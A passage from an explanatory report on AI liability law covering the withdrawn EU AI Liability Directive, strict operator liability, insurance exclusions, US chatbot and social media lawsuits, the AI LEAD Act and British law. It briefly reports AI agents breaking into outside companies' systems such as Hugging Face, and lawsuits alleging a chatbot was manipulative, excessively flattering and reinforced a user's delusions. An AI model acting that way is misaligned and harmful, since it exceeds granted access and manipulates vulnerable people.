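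Replacing the proposed directive with a regulation covering all software would answer several criticisms. It would reduce national differences more than a directive that set only minimum rules, and it would avoid disputes about what counts as AI. But governments that doubted the need for the narrow directive would have to accept a much broader law.

### How the proposal ended

Work on the proposal paused until the AI Act was finished, so Parliament and the Council had made little progress by the end of 2024. Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing. Axel Voss, who was in charge of the proposal in Parliament, planned to publish a draft report in June 2025, with a vote of the full Parliament in February 2026. But in January 2025 Voss told colleagues they should consider dropping the text if it could not add value for businesses, consumers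 or member states, Agence Europe reported.

On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Lawmakers and member states had six months to object. In May, Parliament's internal market committee supported the withdrawal.

The Commission confirmed its decision to withdraw the proposal in July and published the withdrawal formally on 6 October 2025, according to *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, a notice by EAPIL, an association of private international lawyers. The Commission left open whether it would present a revised proposal or try another approach.

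Parliament could have challenged the withdrawal before the European Court of Justice, but its legal affairs committee voted against doing so on 3 December 2025 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*). Verfassungsblog had predicted such a challenge would probably fail unless the Commission had given inadequate reasons. National law therefore still governs fault-based claims over AI.

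The Commission said it withdrew the proposal because of the lack of agreement, particularly the Council's reluctance. The proposal's supporters in Parliament mainly blamed technology companies' pressure for simpler rules, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Voss warned of a "Wild West" in AI liability.

Some also suspected American influence. The announcement came during the week of the Paris AI summit, where US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation and met Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Kroet reports in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that Tiemo Wölken, a German Socialist, requested the Commission's documents on the decision and sued when it did not provide them. Wölken said the requests had given the Commission a chance to clear up rumours.

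The official explanation is credible but incomplete. Governments had been noncommittal in 2022 and openly doubtful by 2024, well before the Paris summit. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* describes the proposal as "always on shaky ground". But the governments' doubts do not explain why the Commission acted when it did, before Parliament had produced a draft report. The Commission's wider drive to simplify EU law is a more likely reason for the timing. The summit may have added pressure, but the closeness of the dates is weak evidence that it did.

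### The calls to bring a law back

The withdrawn directive came up again in autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. In the October plenary debate, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back, Stanciuc reports. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. Voss proposed an international inspection system that would include liability requirements (Soares). The Commission defended the withdrawal.

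Some of the pressure for liability rules comes from the AI industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has raised the idea of a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which the manufacturer has to pay. That is liability for a defective product, which applies even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. The 2024 Product Liability Directive already extends it to software, whereas the 2022 AI Liability Directive proposal would have required the victim to prove carelessness.

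The 2022 proposal would have been somewhat more useful than the 2024 Directive to a business whose systems an AI agent had damaged, because it covered companies as well as individuals. But its disclosure rules would have applied only if the agent counted as a high-risk system under the AI Act. Otherwise, the business would have had to prove the developer's fault using evidence held largely by the developer. Reviving the proposal unchanged would therefore leave out much of what its supporters now want.

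## The case for strict liability of those who operate high-risk systems

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would still have required injured people to prove that somebody was careless. Supporters of strict operator liability want to drop that requirement for the most dangerous machines. They argue that whoever runs a risky machine among the public and profits from it should pay for the harm it causes, even if nobody was at fault and the machine had no defect, as car owners already do in countries such as Germany.

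The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies gave the example of a factory robot that carries heavy parts. Its sensors malfunction, and it leaves the factory and hits a passer-by on the street. Existing rules on motor vehicles may not cover such a robot. The group thought the factory's operator should pay, even if neither the operator nor its staff had made a mistake. The operator could then try to recover the money from the robot's manufacturer if a defect caused the accident.

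The group argued for strict liability on grounds of equal treatment. If a delivery robot is as dangerous to pedestrians as the machines that already carry strict liability, the people it injures should have the same rights as people injured by those machines. The group did not think a technology needed strict liability merely because it was new.

### Which machines and which operators

The Expert Group considered strict liability appropriate for technologies that operate in non-private places and may typically cause significant harm. Whether harm is significant depends on how often it might happen and how severe it might be. For the time being, the group had in mind vehicles, drones, and delivery or cleaning robots above a certain weight and speed, though it gave no figures. Under strict liability, the parents in the Commission's example of the cleaning robot would have to show only that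 the robot hit the pushchair, and would not have to prove why it did.

Strict liability would typically exclude smart home appliances, probably including the robot mower. It might also leave out surgical and industrial robots that stay in one place, because they endanger few people and those people usually have other protection. Patients can bring a contract claim, and factory workers can use compensation schemes for accidents at work.

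The experts argued at length about whether the owner or the manufacturer should be liable. As machines take over from drivers, malfunctions will cause a growing share of accidents, and the manufacturer can prevent those most cheaply. But the owner decides when and where to use the machine, and would pay for the manufacturer's insurance through the machine's price anyway.

The group chose to place strict liability on the "operator", meaning the person who controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from it. There may be more than one. The frontend operator decides on the machine's use, such as someone taking a self-driving car to the shops. The backend operator continues to define how it works, for instance by updating the car's software and maps. Strict liability would fall on whichever had more control over the risk. The group did not use benefit to choose between them because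 it is hard to measure how much a backend operator gains from, say, the data a car collects.

Someone hit by a self-driving car can hardly be expected to know who had more control over it. The group therefore wanted legislators to settle the question in advance for each technology. For highly automated cars, legislators could choose the company that runs the system and registers the car. That company would take out the insurance and recover the cost through its fees.

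### Machines that do a person's job

Strict liability of this kind might not help the patient injured by the surgical robot. For such cases, the Expert Group separately proposed that an operator who uses an autonomous machine in place of a human helper should be as liable for the machine as they would be for the helper.

In many countries an employer is liable only if the helper behaved wrongly, so courts would need a standard for judging the robot. The experts reached no final conclusion, but they favoured judging machines by human standards until machines become better than people at preventing harm. After that, courts would compare a machine with others on the market. A surgical robot that makes a cut twice as long as a human surgeon would have made has clearly fallen short. If the cut is shorter than a human's but longer than the best robots would have made, the court would have to decide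 whether the hospital should have bought a better robot. That question concerns the hospital's own care, so this form of liability comes to resemble negligence as machines improve.

### Making the machine itself liable

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a legal status for robots, so that a robot could owe compensation much as a company can. The Expert Group saw no need for this. A self-driving car could pay its victims only if somebody insured it or gave it money. Its legal status would make no real difference if that money covered the victims' claims, and if it didn't, they would pursue the person who benefits from the car.

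In *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Bertolini and Episcopo (2021) objected to ruling out legal personhood for every technology. A registered entity with minimum capital and insurance would give victims one obvious defendant. The companies that built and ran the machine could hold shares in the entity and bear its losses in proportion. This might work, but the protection for victims would come from the capital and insurance, which legislators could require from an operator without creating a new kind of legal person.

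### Parliament's draft regulation

By 2020 the European Parliament had dropped the idea of legal personality and adopted much of the Expert Group's approach. On 20 October that year it voted by 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a law on operators' liability. Its resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), compares the operator of an AI system to the owner of a car and has a complete draft regulation attached.

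The draft divides AI systems into those on an exhaustive list of high-risk systems and all the rest.

| | Listed high-risk systems | All other AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Strict | Fault, which the court presumes |
| How the operator can avoid paying | Force majeure (an extraordinary outside event) | Force majeure, or proof that the operator was not at fault |
| Insurance | Compulsory | Not compulsory under the draft |
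| Maximum compensation | €2 million for death or injury; €1 million for property damage or serious non-physical harm that causes economic loss | Set by national law |
| Time limit for injury claims | 30 years | Set by national law |

In both cases the victim's own conduct could reduce the compensation, or rule it out if the victim was solely to blame. Operators could not defend themselves by arguing that the system had acted autonomously.

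For unlisted systems, an operator could disprove fault by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates. If a hacker caused the harm and nobody could trace the hacker or make them pay, the operator had to pay instead.

The household with the robot mower would probably have fallen under these milder rules. It might well have escaped liability because it had installed the manufacturer's update, even though that update may have caused the accident. The neighbour would then have been left with a product liability claim against the manufacturer.

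The Commission never proposed the law Parliament wanted, and its own 2022 proposal put off the question of strict liability. Parliament's legal affairs committee commissioned another study, which appeared in July 2025.

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025) compared four options. Bertolini ranked strict liability for high-risk systems first, preferably in a regulation. A new fault-based EU rule, with duties taken from the AI Act, was an acceptable compromise. Bertolini rejected withdrawing the 2022 proposal, which would leave each country to develop its own rules, but thought adopting it unchanged would be even worse, because that would do little for victims and get in the way of a better law.

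### What the caps would mean for victims

Suppose a delivery vehicle on the high-risk list runs into a bus queue and injures five people, each of whom loses €600,000. Their losses total €3 million, but the draft capped compensation for injuries from a single operation of one system at €2 million. Each victim would receive €400,000 and bear the other €200,000, unless they could recover it elsewhere, for instance by suing the manufacturer and proving that the vehicle was defective.

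The European Parliament said it wanted a much lower cap than in product liability law because the draft dealt with harm to one person from one operation. But the draft set a single cap for all the victims of an accident together, so this reason does not fit the rule. Parliament encouraged member states to set up temporary compensation funds for exceptional cases in which losses far exceeded the caps.

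Bertolini would have no caps. In his view, a €2 million cap may be far too high for a smart-home device and is quite inadequate for a driverless car crash with several victims. The argument for a cap is that insurers may refuse to cover a new and unlimited risk. Setting a separate cap for each type of machine, high enough to cover a bad accident with several victims, could meet both concerns. Parliament's research service also considered strict liability with caps in its 2024 study, according to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*.

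### Deciding which systems are high-risk

Bertolini and Episcopo called the Expert Group's test circular, because it defines high risk by the severity and frequency of harm without specifying how severe or how frequent. They also doubted that it should matter whether a machine moves about in public. A smart-home device could set fire to a private house and kill guests who had never accepted the risk, and trading or diagnostic software can do serious harm without moving. This second criticism looks stronger now than it did in 2021, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had no physical form.

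If weight and speed did matter, the law might also encourage factories to buy fixed robots instead of mobile ones, whichever was more useful.

Parliament's list was meant to prevent this kind of uncertainty by letting operators check whether their systems were on it. The Commission would review the list at least every six months. But Parliament left the list blank, so it never had to decide which systems belonged there. Its resolution also made the list less reliable, because an unlisted system that repeatedly caused serious harm would still be subject to strict liability. If the Commission later listed that system, the listing would apply retroactively from the first serious incident.

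The AI Act has since created its own category of high-risk systems. Bertolini thinks a liability law could use it for consistency, if someone certifies in advance which systems belong in it. At present, providers largely make that assessment themselves, and a court might disagree after an accident. The category also reflects political choices more than measured danger. Two similar industrial robots can be treated differently because only one needs certification by an outside body. The category also includes recruitment and credit-scoring software, so it does not fit well with the argument about car owners, which concerns physical danger to strangers.

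Bertolini would prefer to write separate rules for each class of application, as legislators have begun to do for drones and automated cars. This would take longer and require more laws, but each law could name the machines it covered. He would not follow Parliament's draft in creating special rules for all remaining AI systems, because the definition of AI is broad enough to include a smart toothbrush.

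### Operators who cannot change the software

A café that runs two delivery robots cannot inspect or rewrite their software, yet under strict liability it would have to pay if one of them knocked somebody over. The Expert Group's scheme allows for this by making the backend operator liable if it has more control than the café. Parliament's draft instead made all operators jointly liable, except that a backend operator that was also the robot's producer remained under the 1985 Directive and would pay only for a defect. The café would be liable even without a defect, and to recover its money from the company that wrote and updated the software, it would have to prove one.

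Bertolini and Episcopo also criticized the Expert Group's scheme for adding operators to the list of defendants. After a crash, a victim might have claims against the car's producer, its backend operator, its owner and its driver. They argued that this made the case more complicated and that victims might sue the weakest defendant.

Joint liability may not solve this problem. In an example from Bertolini, a man with a bionic arm drives off the road and dies. He may have made a mistake, the arm may have misread his nerve signals, or somebody may have maintained it badly. Joint liability helps when each defendant is responsible for at least part of the harm, but here nobody knows which of them is responsible for any of it. The law could make every operator liable regardless, but then each would have to insure against the whole loss, and several premiums would cover the same risk.

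Bertolini would therefore make a single party liable to the victim. If a business was using the system in its work, that business would pay; otherwise, the company that sold the system under its own name would. Private users would not be liable under this rule. If the law classed the robot mower as high-risk, the neighbour could presumably claim from the manufacturer without proving a defect.

This would make it much easier for victims to know whom to sue, but the café would still be liable for software it cannot change. Bertolini answers that the liable business can insure itself, raise its prices and recover money from its suppliers. A company that has paid many victims of the same fault can combine those losses into one claim against the manufacturer. That works for the owner of a large fleet, but not for a café that has had one accident. Bertolini and Episcopo had already warned in 2021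 that a weaker defendant might lack the money or the incentive to pursue the manufacturer.

A small operator's best protection is probably its insurer. Under Parliament's draft, an insurer that had paid a victim would take over the victim's claims against anyone else responsible, and it can better afford a lawsuit over defective software than a small operator such as a café can.

### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

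Parliament's draft required both frontend and backend operators of high-risk systems to have liability insurance. The Expert Group was more cautious and thought compulsory insurance made most sense where accidents could be frequent or severe and operators could not pay for them alone. If no insurer would cover a new machine, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban on using it.

Insurers normally base premiums on past claims, and new technologies have few. The European Parliament acknowledged this problem but hoped that data recorded by the machines would help insurers estimate the risks. It asked the Commission to work with insurers on affordable policies.

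Bertolini and Episcopo doubted that insurance would always work, because a market may fail to develop if the risks are impossible to calculate or if there are too few users to share them. In those cases they preferred no-fault compensation funds, which pay victims without deciding who was to blame. Taxes or public subsidies could finance the funds.

The Expert Group proposed a smaller role for such funds. Where insurance was compulsory, a fund should compensate people injured by an unidentified or uninsured machine, as funds already do for road accidents. The group also suggested a scheme for people seriously injured by cybercrime, modelled on compensation for victims of violent crime. Parliament opposed using public money at EU level to fill gaps in insurance.

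In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) cites nuclear power and vaccine injuries as precedents for public support. Private insurers cover nuclear losses up to a limit, beyond which the state often has to step in, and public schemes compensate people injured by vaccines. Tran notes that public money is harder to justify for AI, which does not always provide a clear public benefit as vaccination does. This objection is stronger for a pizza-delivery robot than for a bionic arm that lets a disabled person drive.

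### What insurers offer and exclude in 2026

US insurers have begun to exclude some AI risks from businesses' general liability policies. In January 2026 the data company Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

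Verisk's definition covers trained systems that can create "content or responses", Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports. This clearly includes chatbots. It could also include a delivery robot that navigates using a generative model, though a court might have to decide whether a steering command is a "response".

The insurer Berkley has gone further with an AI exclusion it calls "absolute", according to Jones Day (2026). The law firm adds that cyber or property insurance may still cover some losses, such as lost business after an AI logistics platform fails.

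State regulators have raised few objections. They had approved more than 41 per cent of the exclusions that insurers submitted and rejected less than 1 per cent, according to Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. It is less clear how many policies will contain them. An insurance lawyer told Carrier Management in July 2026 that she expected insurers to adopt the exclusions quickly, but that they were still considering their options.

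Some insurers are offering explicit cover for AI, though the law firm Fenwick describes exclusions as more common. Tran reports that major insurers are piloting policies for financial losses caused by chatbot errors. The exclusions may also help a separate market develop. Darryl Smith, a lawyer quoted in *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, thinks the standard wording will help insurers define and price AI risks.

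These developments mostly concern generative AI and voluntary American policies, so they are only indirect evidence of the cost of insuring a delivery robot in Europe. But they suggest that legislators cannot rely on ordinary business insurance to cover injuries caused by AI. A European law that made insurance compulsory might need specialist policies for such injuries, but the pilots Tran describes cover financial losses.

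## Whether software and AI services count as products: the American and British debates

EU legislation defines software as a product. American judges are deciding case by case whether it is one, mostly in lawsuits over chatbots and social media. Great Britain still relies on a 1987 statute whose definition of a product does not mention software.

Whether software counts as a product can decide who wins a case, because strict product liability applies only to products. If a separately bought navigation app causes a robot mower to injure a neighbour, and the app counts as a service or as information, the neighbour usually has to prove that the app's developer was negligent. The household that bought the app could sue for breach of contract instead, although software licences often limit what the developer owes its customers.

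### Tangible goods and ideas

American product liability is mostly state law developed by judges. Many of them consult the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement (Third) of Torts defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible goods. Claimants can therefore argue that a popular app is a product, since it resembles mass-produced goods in most respects except that it is intangible.

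Florida follows the older Restatement (Second), which gives only examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a chatbot ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, explains that the state's highest court approaches new situations by considering the purpose of strict liability and what courts elsewhere have decided. The state court has extended strict liability in this way to protect injured bystanders and to cover companies that lease out goods.

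Courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a book to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, reasoning that a chart is a technical tool like a compass. The court suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also count as a product.

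Judges took the same approach when claimants blamed entertainment for violence. One mother said that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and other claimants blamed *Dungeons & Dragons*, films and websites. The courts separated the physical object from the ideas it carried, so a game disc could be a defective product if it shattered and cut somebody, but not because the story on it was violent.

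Apps are harder to divide in this way, and courts disagree about them. In 2023 a California state court found that Facebook, as a platform connecting its users, was closer to a service than a product. It did not consider whether Facebook's recommendation algorithms might be products. A federal court in California held the same year that alleged defects in how social media platforms worked were comparable to defects in tangible property.

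Two Florida cases show how claimants can avoid the rule about ideas. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a driver for the ride-hailing company hit the claimant, who argued that the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim was about the app itself, not any idea it conveyed. In a 2024 case against the dating app Grindr, the claimant objected to the lack of age checks and to an interface that showed the nearest users first. A recommended ruling treated these as complaints about design, but the parties ended the case before the court adopted the recommendation.

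### The chatbot case that moved the line

In *Garcia*, the court had to apply this distinction to a program that writes its own messages. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months and his mental health declined. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

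Garcia sued the developer, Character Technologies, as well as its two founders and Google. Her complaint objected to the app's content, such as sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. It also objected to the app's design, alleging that the app did not check users' ages, offered no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering.

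The company argued that the app was a service. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that it also argued that software is not a tangible good. In May 2025 the judge ruled that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from its design and not from the ideas it expressed. Conversations may ultimately have harmed Sewell, but Garcia alleged that the design defects had made those conversations possible.

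Google also remained exposed to liability, because the judge found that Garcia had adequately alleged that it aided and abetted Character Technologies by supplying computing services tailored to the developer's needs. A company that only provided a service open to everyone would have been in a stronger position.

This was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case before anyone has examined the evidence. At that stage, the judge must assume that the claimant's alleged facts are true and decide only whether they plausibly support a claim. Garcia would still have had to prove to a jury that the design was defective and had caused her son's death, but the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

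The trial judge's ruling has been influential, although it does not bind other courts. Chambers' practice guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats it as a sign that courts are extending their analysis of social media design to separate AI systems.

The distinction between design and content worked well in the Lyft case, where the content of the app's messages did not matter. It is much harder to draw for a chatbot, whose developer designs it to produce messages. A lack of age checks is plainly a matter of design, but a character's stutter is both a design choice and part of what the character says. A claimant can also describe almost any harmful answer as the result of poor training. If courts accepted every such description, they would abandon the rule about ideas, but rejecting them all would make chatbots nearly immune from product liability.

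### The suits against OpenAI

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in August 2025 after he died by suicide. They claimed strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Pleading negligence as well protects claimants if a court decides that ChatGPT is not a product.

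Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. They accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and excessively flattering (Fortune (2025)). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a California court brought twelve cases together in February 2026 as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Despite the name given to the cases, the court has not decided that ChatGPT is a product. It coordinated them because they raise common questions, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents several of the claimants.

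Some of the people who died had not used ChatGPT themselves. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son, says that the chatbot reinforced his delusions about her (Fortune (2025)). Much like the mower's neighbour, Adams had no contract and no opportunity to avoid the risk. But her estate's central complaint is about what ChatGPT told her son, so the complaint is harder to separate from content than one about missing age checks.

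Families of victims of a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, have also sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT was defective because it did not challenge the shooter, and that OpenAI was negligent because it did not report her to the authorities after her account was flagged (Michigan Public (2026)). The negligence claim concerns the company's own conduct, so it does not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product.

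In a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Even if a court called ChatGPT a product, the claimant would still have to connect a defect in it to another person's crime.

In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on the same day, mainly over allegedly unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Iowa brought a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. A state that accuses a company of misleading the public does not have to show that software is a product, so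 its case may be easier to bring than an injured person's claim for compensation.

In the same week, lawyers filed four private suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. His family says months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes ChatGPT's ability to create dependency as a design defect and expects the Habib case to join the coordinated proceedings. The claim that OpenAI should not have let a child have these conversations fits the reasoning in *Garcia*, but a claim that the philosophy itself was harmful looks more like the claims in the cases about books.

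The families were still fighting OpenAI in court at the beginning of December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reports.

### What the social media trials decided

The social media cases have gone further. A woman known in court as Kaley said that the attention-grabbing design of YouTube and Meta's Instagram had addicted her as a child. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent in the design or operation of their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay (2026)). It also found that they had failed to warn of the dangers, and ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question (Good Morning America). She won $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and Meta had to pay 70 per cent (Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026)).

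The jury in this case found negligence, although commentators often discuss the case as product liability. The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, had dismissed the strict product liability claims in 2023 but let the negligence claims proceed. The verdict therefore shows that a claimant can win over harmful software design without proving that the software is a product. Doing so took a five-week trial in which Kaley had to prove that two of the world's largest companies had been careless.

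In June, Kuhl refused to order a new trial. She rejected the companies' defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects websites from many claims over content posted by others (Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026)). She also found that free-speech law did not bar claims about addictive features (Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026)). Both companies had moved to appeal by July (Fortune (2026)).

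Not everyone who bears a cost can recover it through a negligence claim. A California appeals court has refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

In August 2026, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. The states had accused it of deliberately designing addictive features and hiding this from the public. The settlement also requires design changes, including daily time limits for children and no push notifications during school hours (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). It puts pressure on other companies to change their designs but creates no legal rule about whether a platform is a product.

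| Case | Position at the latest report | Has anyone been found liable? |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Judge let the design claims proceed in May 2025; settled in 2026 | No |
| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* | Coordinated in February 2026; still in dispute in December | No |
| Kaley's case against Meta and YouTube | Jury verdict in March 2026, upheld in June; companies appealing | Yes, for negligence |
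| New Mexico against Meta | Jury imposed a $375 million penalty in March 2026 | Yes, under state protection laws |
| States' case against Meta | Settled for $17 billion in August 2026 | No |

None of these cases has produced a finding that an AI system was a defective product.

### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle the question by statute. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*. It would let people sue in federal court over harm from a "covered product", which it defines as any AI system.

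The bill's definition of an AI system is very broad, covering software that can make or facilitate predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions using algorithmic methods, "whether dynamic or static". The robot mower's navigation app would clearly qualify, but a spreadsheet that recommends when to reorder stock might too. The bill would therefore settle the status of much ordinary software as well as AI.

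A developer would be liable on any of four grounds:

- it did not take reasonable care in designing the system;
- it did not take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings;
- the system did not match an express promise the developer had made about it;
- the system was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition when sold or distributed.

The first two grounds are forms of negligence, while the fourth imposes strict liability. The claimant would have to prove each ground on the balance of probabilities and show that it caused the harm.

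The bill defines design to include the choice of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system, so a developer could not avoid a design claim merely by arguing that nobody had programmed the behaviour. But the fourth ground refers to the system's condition at the time of sale or distribution, which could raise the European argument about updates again. If an update made the mower's app dangerous, a court would have to decide whether sending the update was a new distribution.

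Deployers, who use or operate a system, would generally be liable only if they substantially modified or intentionally misused it. They could also be held liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Developers could not use contracts to waive people's rights or unreasonably limit their own liability. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, which would make it easier for claimants to find someone to sue.

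The bill is less clear about whether businesses can sue. Two of its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the section on who may sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general. A company might therefore be unable to sue under the bill if an AI agent damaged its systems.

The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed it as "Introduced" in August 2026. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

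### The argument that AI output is speech

Some opponents argue that the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech, should stop many of these claims. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, says the amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The page criticises the judge in *Garcia* for considering the issue only briefly.

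Character Technologies had compared its chatbots to video game characters and to people talking on social media, both of which involve protected speech. The judge accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had not explained how its chatbots resembled protected media. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through devices such as plot and dialogue, so the company needed to show that words assembled by a language model were also expressive.

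The judge in *Garcia* drew on a 2024 opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett. If a company writes an algorithm to remove posts supporting a particular view, the algorithm carries out a human choice about expression. Barrett asked whether the same is true if the company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets a language model decide what that means. The judge thought Character.AI was closer to the second case.

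This is a reasonable doubt about who is speaking, but it does not fully answer the opponents' point about listeners. People read a chatbot's answers for ideas and information, as they read a book, and a developer afraid of being sued might remove useful answers along with dangerous ones. That risk is greatest in lawsuits over what a chatbot said. It is much smaller in a lawsuit claiming that the app should have checked a child's age, and almost nonexistent in one over a mower's steering commands.

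A ruling that AI output is speech would not end every claim either, because American courts allow people to sue for defamation and fraud, which can consist entirely of words. Congress also cannot remove the constitutional question. According to the AI LEAD Act's findings, the act sets rules "without implicating expressive speech", but its liability sections do not separate design from content, so courts would still have to do so.

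### Innovation and federal pre-emption

Another objection is that lawsuits could stop useful technology from developing. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that *Garcia* would encourage more suits and that claimants' lawyers might eventually "extinguish the AI industry". It added that early victories might prove to be false hope for claimants. More suits did follow, but AI's rapid growth since then suggests that the warning about the industry was too gloomy. The objection is stronger for small developers, who may be unable to afford to defend even a case they would win.

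Dickinson sees demands for special AI laws as part of an old cycle in which people marvel at a technology, come to fear it and then regulate it. Earlier examples include the printing press, comic books and video games. This is an argument against the AI LEAD Act but not obviously against *Garcia*, in which a judge adapted general law to a new case, as Dickinson recommends. The bill's sponsors can answer that it does not tell developers how to build their systems. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it only holds companies accountable for their choices. Companies have a better complaint, which is that the bill would apply to new lawsuits even if the harm occurred before it became law.

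Other opponents want federal pre-emption, a federal law that overrides state law. They argue mainly that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. States enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1.

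Depending on its wording, such a moratorium might not have affected claims like Garcia's, which relied on general liability law that applies to chairs and water heaters as well as chatbots. To protect developers from product liability, Congress would probably have to override state tort law explicitly. People injured by AI could then have fewer rights than people injured by other goods, unless Congress created a federal claim to replace the state ones.

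The AI LEAD Act would create a federal claim and override state law only where the two conflict. States could still adopt stronger protections, so a developer could face different rules in every state, even though the bill's findings list "unpredictable allocations of liability" as a problem. Injured people would gain a guaranteed minimum of protection, but companies would not get the uniform rules that the EU's 2024 Directive is meant to provide.

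### Britain and Northern Ireland

Great Britain applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the 1985 Directive and remained in force after the UK left the EU. The Act defines a product as any goods or electricity, including components, so it is unclear whether separately downloaded apps count as products, as it was under the Directive.

British case law gives developers some support for arguing that software is not a product. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), a Court of Appeal judge remarked that a disk containing a program is goods but the program itself is not. The remark concerned contract law and does not bind later courts. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 has since given consumers contractual rights over faulty digital content, but these do not help a neighbour injured because of a faulty app that someone else bought.

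In 2025 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, took on a review of product liability. One of its main questions is whether the 1987 Act still works for software, AI and other digital technology. The government and Parliament will decide whether to adopt any recommendations.

Copying the EU's definition would change little for British developers that already sell to EU consumers, because they face the new rules there. Developers that sell only in Britain would take on a new liability. Britain could instead let its courts decide, as American courts are doing, but the American cases show that this can take a long time and depends heavily on injured people being able to pay for a lawsuit.

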